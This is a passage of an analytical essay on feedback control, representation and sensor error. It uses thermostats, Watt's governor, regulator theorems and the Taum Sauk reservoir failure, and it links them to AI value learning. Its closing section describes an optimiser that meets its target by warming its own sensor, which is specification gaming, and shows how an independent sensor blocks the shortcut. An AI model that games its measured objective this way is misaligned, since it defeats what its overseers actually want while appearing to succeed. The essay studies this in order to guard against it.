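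The philosopher Fred Dretske used this strip as an example of a very simple representation. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, explains the reasoning behind such accounts. A state carries information about something if it reliably varies with it, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. Representation requires more, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. The usual solution is to require that the state also have the function of carrying that information. Manufacturers build the strip into the furnace switch because its shape indicates the room's temperature, so indicating that temperature becomes its function. A strip that bends by the wrong amount then misrepresents the room's temperature.

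The heat anticipator, a small resistor that warms the strip while the furnace runs, complicates this account. When the furnace stops, the strip is warmer than the room, as the designers intended. This is an error if the strip's job is to indicate the room's present temperature, but not if its job is to indicate when the furnace should stop. The design history is the same under both descriptions, so it doesn't always determine what a state represents.

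The dial is more plausibly a representation of the goal than the strip is. A digital thermostat stores the setpoint as a number and subtracts the sensor reading from it, and changing that number changes the temperature at which the loop settles. Some controllers, however, have nothing like a dial.

### Watt's governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a nearly steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the linkage opens the valve.

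The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1995) compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve and then move it. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps, and van Gelder concluded that it represents nothing.

One of van Gelder's arguments is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they rely on the idea without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle that a linkage could use. Anyone explaining the governor to a newcomer would start by explaining how the angle registers the speed.

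Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't amount to representation, and that the two don't even correlate here, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel accepts that correlation isn't enough, but points out that the valve mechanism uses the angle as an indicator of speed. The lag makes this indicator partly wrong, but a representation can be wrong. Bechtel adopts the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a representation can even be wrong every time. On this view, a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks.

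Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too complex for one simply to represent the other. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can represent a quantity and also help to change it. A thermostat's reading does both when it switches on the boiler.

Bechtel has the better of this exchange, but the replies concern only the engine's current speed. They don't show that the governor represents the speed it is supposed to hold. In the simplest design, with light arms of length ℓ hinged on the spindle's axis, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

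cos θ = g/(ℓ·ω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's rate of rotation. With arms half a metre long, an angle of 45° corresponds to about 50 revolutions per minute. A heavier load needs more steam, so the arms have to hang lower. If they settle at 40°, the spindle turns at about 48. No part of the governor stores the number 50. The speed follows from gravity, the length of the arms, the linkage and the load.

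Van Gelder and Port, also in 1995, allowed that states and even parameter settings of such systems could count as representations. On that view, the length of the governor's arms might represent the desired speed. But Bechtel's account also requires that something use the representation, and no part of the governor uses the arms' length as information about how fast the engine should go.

A control loop can hold the wrong value even if it has no stored setpoint. If a belt drives the governor's spindle and slips by 10 percent, the engine has to run about 11 percent faster to bring the arms to the same angle. Like the undersized tyre, this is an ordinary bias rather than a Goodhart effect.

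Living things also have loops of this kind. Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, describes a group of hunger-related neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect the motivation to eat, pain tolerance and the production of body heat. Byrnes calls this feedback control but finds no clear setpoint, comparator or error signal in it.

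### What two theorems prove

Premise 4 would be in doubt if every successful controller had to contain a model of what it controls. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to prove this requirement in 1970 with their *good regulator theorem*, whose slogan is "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator observes a random disturbance S and takes an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes Z as predictable as possible. They measure this by entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on few outcomes. They also require the regulator to avoid needless randomness. They prove that R must then be a function of S, so the regulator always responds to the same disturbance with the same action.

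To prove this, suppose that the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in response to the same disturbance, and that A is at least as likely as B overall. A regulator that always produced A for that disturbance would concentrate the probability further and lower the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't the best one. If two actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random doesn't raise the entropy, but the rule against needless randomness excludes it.

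This implies little about the room, as a small example shows. The table gives the room temperature for two kinds of weather and three heater settings.

| | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 13 °C | 17 °C | 21 °C |
| Mild day | 17 °C | 21 °C | 25 °C |

One regulator sets the heating to high on cold days and low on mild days, which keeps the room at 21 °C. Another sets it to low on cold days and off on mild days, which keeps the room at 17 °C. They rank equally under the theorem because both make the outcome perfectly predictable, but a household that wanted 21 °C would prefer the first.

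The theorem also uses the word "model" loosely. In a cellar that the weather doesn't reach, the best regulator takes the same action every day. A constant action is still a function of the weather, so this regulator satisfies the theorem even though it contains no information about the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the disturbance perfectly, whereas a thermostat senses only the resulting temperature, through a sensor that may be wrong.

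Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. They prove a broader theorem, in which having a model means an observer can interpret the system as updating beliefs about its environment. The observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial, so the theorem doesn't show that a thermostat contains a description of the room.

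The *internal model principle* is more specific. As Sontag roughly states it in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, a system that fully adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a part that can itself generate all of them. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a version for linear systems in the mid-1970s. It applies to robust controllers, which still remove the error when the details of the system change slightly.

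For constant disturbances, the required part is an integrator. A constant disturbance w obeys dw/dt = 0. The integral term I obeys

dI/dt = kᵢ·e,

and once the error e is zero, this also becomes dI/dt = 0. Both quantities then stay at whatever value they have. It isn't hard to see why the controller needs such a part. When the error is zero, the controller receives the same input on a cold day as on a mild one, but it has to deliver more heat on the cold day. The difference can only come from something stored inside it that keeps its value without any input.

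Other disturbances need other models. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the example of an oscillator for a disturbance that follows a sine wave. A disturbance that grows steadily needs two integrators in a row, so a loop with only one leaves a tiny constant error when its sensor drifts steadily.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* explains that the internal model principle requires the controller to copy the source of the disturbances. It doesn't require a copy of the heater and the room, though designers use knowledge of them to make the loop stable. The source need not be a real object. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Wonham called the environment in these proofs a "convenient fiction" that stands in for whatever the controller has to compensate for. The paper also says one assumption behind the nonlinear version of the principle is hard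 to motivate.

More importantly for premise 4, the objective in *The Algorithmic Regulator* is to bring r − y to zero, and a loop can do that while the room is at the wrong temperature. The integral term may well represent a load, but neither this principle nor Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that anything in the loop represents the target variable.

### Which temperature the thermostat is about

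William Powers, who built a theory of behaviour on feedback control, held that control systems control what they sense. In *Living Control Systems* (1989), he adds that the loop also holds the outside quantity steady, provided the sensor's properties don't change.

Powers proposed a test for what a system controls. An experimenter guesses which quantity the system controls, calculates how far a small disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves much less than that, the guess was a good one. In one of Powers's examples, a soldier stands at attention with an arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram would lift a limp arm to about 30 degrees from the vertical, but the soldier's arm moves only one degree.

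The same test works on the heater that warms its own sensor. In the earlier example, full power warmed the room by 25 °C and the sensor by another 5 °C, and integral action held the reading at its setpoint. An experimenter could wait for the outdoor temperature to fall by 9 °C, or place a lamp that warms the sensor by 3 °C.

| Disturbance | Change in reading, heater fixed | Change in reading, loop working | Change in room, heater fixed | Change in room, loop working |
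|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors 9 °C colder | −9 °C | 0 | −9 °C | −1.5 °C |
| Lamp warms the sensor by 3 °C | +3 °C | 0 | 0 | −2.5 °C |

By Powers's test, the loop controls the sensor reading, because only the reading stays steady in both experiments. The cold weather alone would suggest that the loop controls the room temperature, though not very well. The lamp rules this out because it would not change the temperature of an uncontrolled room, yet the working loop responds to it by cooling the room.

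Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, takes the same view of people. A pilot flying on instruments controls the displayed pitch, roll and yaw, and the aircraft's actual motion is a side effect of that control, even though it matters to the passengers. Marken's simplified equations treat the perceived signal and the controlled variable as equal, so they have no term for instrument error. They correctly describe a well-placed thermostat, but would need an extra term to describe one whose reading differs from the room temperature.

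What a loop controls need not be what its internal states represent. Powers's test looks only at present behaviour, whereas Dretske's account looks at why the manufacturer chose the sensor, and the manufacturer chose it to indicate the temperature of the room. Whether a thermostat's reading is wrong depends on which quantity we suppose it stands for:

| What the reading stands for | Thermostat beside a radiator | Aged thermistor |
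|---|---|---|
| Resistance of the thermistor | Correct | Correct |
| Temperature of the air at the sensor | Correct | Wrong |
| Temperature of the room | Wrong | Wrong |

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, doubts that a thermostat's workings determine a single goal. In an online discussion, Steiner points out that we could say the thermostat wants only its sensor to be at the right temperature, or the whole room, or the whole world. While the thermostat works normally, its behaviour fits all three descriptions. Another participant replied that having a goal requires a fact about which situations would satisfy it, including situations that never arise, and that there are such facts about humans even if there are none about thermostats.

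Steiner is less sure about humans, arguing in *Reducing Goodhart* that people are physical systems too, so anyone who infers their preferences has to choose how to model them. There would then be no single set of true values for a proxy to depart from, only different sets of inferred values that disagree. This matters more for an AI system that has to work out what people want than for a cold room, where the household can say it wanted 21 °C.

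If the reading represents only the temperature of the air at the sensor, the thermostat beside the radiator has made no error of its own, because it correctly registered 21 °C and held that air at the setpoint. Premise 4 is then true, because nothing in the loop represents a room at 21 °C. If the reading and the dial represent the room's temperature, the thermostat does represent its goal and wrongly registers it as achieved, so premise 4 is false.

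The failure doesn't depend on whether any part of the controller represents the temperature of the room. The heater that warms its own sensor leaves the room at the same temperature either way, and would do so even if the factory had fixed the contact at 21 °C and left out the dial. Something has to determine where the loop settles, but the position of a contact can do that, as the length of the arms helps to do in Watt's governor.

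### One reading and two unknowns

The controller can't correct an error that it has no way of detecting. Let w be the temperature the room would have without heating, which depends on the weather and the building, and let h be the number of degrees by which the heater warms it. Then

x = w + h,

y = x + n.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = h + (w + n). The controller has the reading y and can work out h from its own output, so it can calculate the sum w + n, but not w or n separately.

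Suppose the heater supplies 15 °C of warming and the sensor reads 21 °C, so the unheated room's temperature and the sensor's error add up to 6 °C. The unheated room might be at 6 °C with a perfect sensor, which puts the heated room at 21 °C. Or the unheated room might be at 3 °C with a sensor that reads three degrees too high, which puts the heated room at 18 °C. Changing the heater's output doesn't distinguish the two cases, because two more degrees of heating raise the reading by two degrees in both, and switching the heater off brings it to 6 °C in both.

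A longer record doesn't help either, as long as the load and the bias stay constant. If the weather varies, the controller can follow the changes, but it still can't distinguish a low average temperature from a sensor that reads too low. It needs another source of information about w or x.

### Adding sensors

Two sensors in the same place give the readings y₁ = x + n₁ and y₂ = x + n₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

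y₁ − y₂ = n₁ − n₂.

Subtracting one sensor's reading from the other's cancels out the room temperature, including the effect of the weather. Any lasting difference must come from the sensors, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Detecting a disagreement may be enough if the system can safely stop. Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes on the 737 MAX would not have identified the faulty one, but MCAS could have stopped acting when they disagreed.

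A controller with three sensors can vote by taking the median, or middle value, of their readings. If the readings are 21.0, 21.2 and 24.1 °C, the median is 21.2 °C, and it would be the same if the bad sensor read 40 °C. The average is 22.1 °C, which the bad sensor has raised by about a degree.

Shutdown systems use similar voting, and the voting rule sets the balance between false alarms and missed emergencies. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of giving a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real emergency, and that the sensors fail independently.

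| Rule for shutting down | False alarm | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

False alarms had been a nuisance at Taum Sauk, and a contractor changed the backup system from the "either" rule to the "both" rule. With these invented figures, the same change makes a missed emergency about 200 times as likely.

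All three rules rely on independence. If there is a 0.2 percent chance that a single cause disables every sensor at once, no rule can reduce the chance of a missed emergency below 0.2 percent. Let c be an error that all the sensors share, so that each reading is

yᵢ = x + c + nᵢ.

The shared error cancels from every comparison between sensors. It passes undiminished into the average and the median.

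### The gauges in one pipe

The main level gauges at Taum Sauk shared an error of this kind because they all hung in the same loose pipe, and the controller averaged their readings.

Comparing the gauges with one another misled the staff in September 2005. According to an e-mail quoted by Hendron and colleagues, the gauge that the staff dropped from the average had read a foot higher than the other two. Dropping it should have lowered the average by a third of a foot, but the average rose from about 1,596 ft to 1,596.2 ft, so either the e-mail gives the wrong direction or something else had changed. The two remaining gauges agreed with each other, but the e-mail's writer estimated at the wall that both read about 0.4 ft too low.

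Tests after the accident found another way for gauges to agree on a wrong value. Before correction, the two remaining sensors read 7.86 ft and 0.85 ft too high. The control program subtracted 9.38 ft from the first and 2.4 ft from the second, but the test report gave no basis for either figure. If the sensors had been at their design height, both corrected readings would have been about 1.5 ft too low and within an inch of each other.

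The separate pressure gauge at the power plant didn't depend on the pipe. It was connected to the *penstock*, the conduit that carries water between the reservoir and the power plant. In the first three months of 2005, its readings were very close to those of the reservoir sensors. On 13 December, the day before the accident, they were not:

| Time on 13 December | Reservoir sensors | Penstock gauge | Difference |
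|---|---|---|---|
| 05:50, just after filling | 1,591.68 ft | 1,595.88 ft | 4.20 ft |
| 07:20, after the level had fallen | 1,581.52 ft | 1,585.71 ft | 4.19 ft |

The difference hardly changed when the water dropped by ten feet. A gauge with the wrong scale would probably have shown a different error at a different depth, so the nearly constant difference suggests that the sensors had moved.

The penstock gauge was less accurate than the reservoir sensors by the usual standard. Hendron and colleagues explain that accuracy is typically a percentage of a gauge's full range, which was about 900 ft for the penstock gauge and 235 ft for the reservoir sensors. If both were accurate to a quarter of a percent, the penstock gauge could be off by more than 2 ft and the reservoir sensors by about 0.6 ft. The penstock gauge also needed a correction whenever water was flowing. It was therefore a poor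 choice for stopping the pumps, but a good one for checking the reservoir sensors while the pumps were idle. Because its errors had different causes, it would have revealed a problem that the three reservoir sensors, all in the same pipe, could not.

### Predicting the reading

Engineers can check a sensor against a second sensor or against a model of the process that predicts its reading. With a model, they monitor the *residual*, the difference between the actual and predicted readings.

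In a simple model of the heater that warms its own sensor, the room temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus 25 °C times the heater's output as a fraction of full power. When it is 11 °C outside, the heater runs at a third of full power, so the model predicts 19.3 °C. The thermostat reads 21 °C, and the residual of 1.7 °C equals the sensor's error. When it is −4 °C outside, the model predicts 16.8 °C, and the residual of 4.2 °C again equals the sensor's error.

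This works only if the 25 °C figure comes from a source other than the thermostat, such as a separate thermometer in the middle of the room. An engineer who calculated it from the thermostat's own readings would get 30 °C, because the heater raises the reading by that much at full power. The model would then include the sensor's error, so its predictions would match the readings every day of the year and the fault would go undetected.

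Even with a good model, a residual has more than one possible cause. On the 11 °C day, sunshine that warms the room by 1.7 °C produces the same residual as the badly placed sensor. The engineer has to tell the two apart by how the residual changes over time. A residual due to the sun varies with the time of day and the cloud cover, while one due to the radiator varies with the heater's output.

At Taum Sauk, the model could have just multiplied the pumping rate by the time. This would have given a residual of about 2 ft by the end of the twelve minutes when the reading stayed flat. Such a model predicts only how much the level should change, so it can't reveal an error from before the pumps started. The penstock gauge could reveal that kind of error because it measured the level itself.

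The operators had graphs of the measured water level over time but, as far as Hendron and colleagues' interviews show, no predicted level to compare it with. When asked about unusual readings, only one operator recalled any. That operator had once or twice seen the level "freeze up momentarily" and return to normal after a reset.

### Choosing what to control

Someone must choose which variable to measure before a bad sensor can be detected. The chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad developed a method for making that choice. The designer writes down a cost function that expresses what people actually want, then supposes that a simple controller holds a candidate variable at a constant setpoint. For each likely disturbance and measurement error, the *loss* is the resulting cost minus the lowest cost achievable under the same conditions. The designer prefers the candidate whose loss stays small.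 Skogestad calls the result *self-optimizing control* when the loss remains acceptable without anyone recalculating the setpoint.

Suppose a room should be at 21 °C, and the loss is the square of its deviation from that temperature. The outdoor temperature is usually 5 °C but can be 9 °C higher or lower. The designer could use a thermostat beside the radiator, with its setpoint raised to suit the usual weather, use a thermostat on the far wall that the radiator doesn't warm directly, or keep the heater's power constant. The heater is strong enough to keep the room at 21 °C across this range of outdoor temperatures, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

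| Variable held constant | Largest departure from 21 °C | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heater power | 9 °C | 81 |
| Accurate thermostat beside the radiator | 1.5 °C | 2.25 |
| Far thermostat, accurate to within 1 °C | 1 °C | 1 |
| Far thermostat, accurate to within 2 °C | 2 °C | 4 |

The far wall is the better place if its thermostat is accurate to within 1 °C, but not if its error can reach 2 °C. If we compared the sensors only by how precisely each measures the air around it, we would always choose the one beside the radiator. We couldn't choose between the thermostats only by how steadily each loop holds its own reading, because integral action holds every reading at its setpoint.

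The method depends on writing the cost function in terms of the room. The finished controller contains only a sensor and a setpoint, not that cost function. If premise 4 is true of the controller, the designer has represented the goal for it. The controller works well as long as the designer's assumptions about disturbances and errors hold.

### Whether noticing takes a model

In each of these examples, detecting a bad reading required information from another source. At Taum Sauk, that information could come from the penstock gauge, the known pumping rate or a look over the wall. For the thermostat, it came from the outdoor temperature and a separate measurement of what the heater does. This suggests that a system needs some model of the target variable, separate from the reading, to notice that the reading no longer matches it.

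Simple voting looks like a counterexample, because a circuit that picks the median of three readings rejects a bad sensor without storing a prediction of the room temperature or a description of how rooms warm up.

The circuit can detect a bad sensor because an engineer has put the three sensors where they ought to agree. If someone instead installs them in a warm kitchen, a warm living room and a cold bedroom, the same circuit will reject the accurate bedroom sensor, and the person sleeping there will be cold. The assumption that all three readings reflect one temperature, with independent errors, is the engineer's, and it is false in this house.

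We could call that assumption a model, but then the claim is nearly as weak as the good regulator theorem, in which a constant action can count as a model of the weather. If a model has to be an internal state that predicts or describes the target, then, as voting shows, a device can detect a bad sensor without one, but it still needs information that reaches it by a route the fault hasn't affected.

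Some checks need only the original sensor and a fact about its normal readings, which an engineer supplies before any fault occurs. At Crystal River 3, false signals went to fixed values when the power failed. A monitor could flag any signal that stops fluctuating, because readings from a running reactor never stay perfectly still. Such a monitor would miss the error in the thermostat beside the radiator, whose reading keeps fluctuating normally around the wrong temperature.

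An independent route can also stop a system from gaming its specification. The cost minimiser in the earlier example had a radiator, which warmed the whole room by 10 °C per kilowatt, and a lamp, which warmed the nearby sensor by 100 °C per kilowatt and the room by only 10 °C. Putting two more sensors beside the first would change nothing, because the lamp would warm all three equally and they would agree. Now suppose the minimiser must also bring a sensor on the far side of the room to 21 °C. With 15 °C of warming to supply, the powers p₁ for the radiator and p₂ for the lamp have to satisfy

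10·p₁ + 100·p₂ = 15 and 10·p₁ + 10·p₂ = 15.

The only solution is 1.5 kW from the radiator and nothing from the lamp, so the room reaches 21 °C. If the minimiser could also switch on a second lamp beside the far sensor, it would have a shortcut again.
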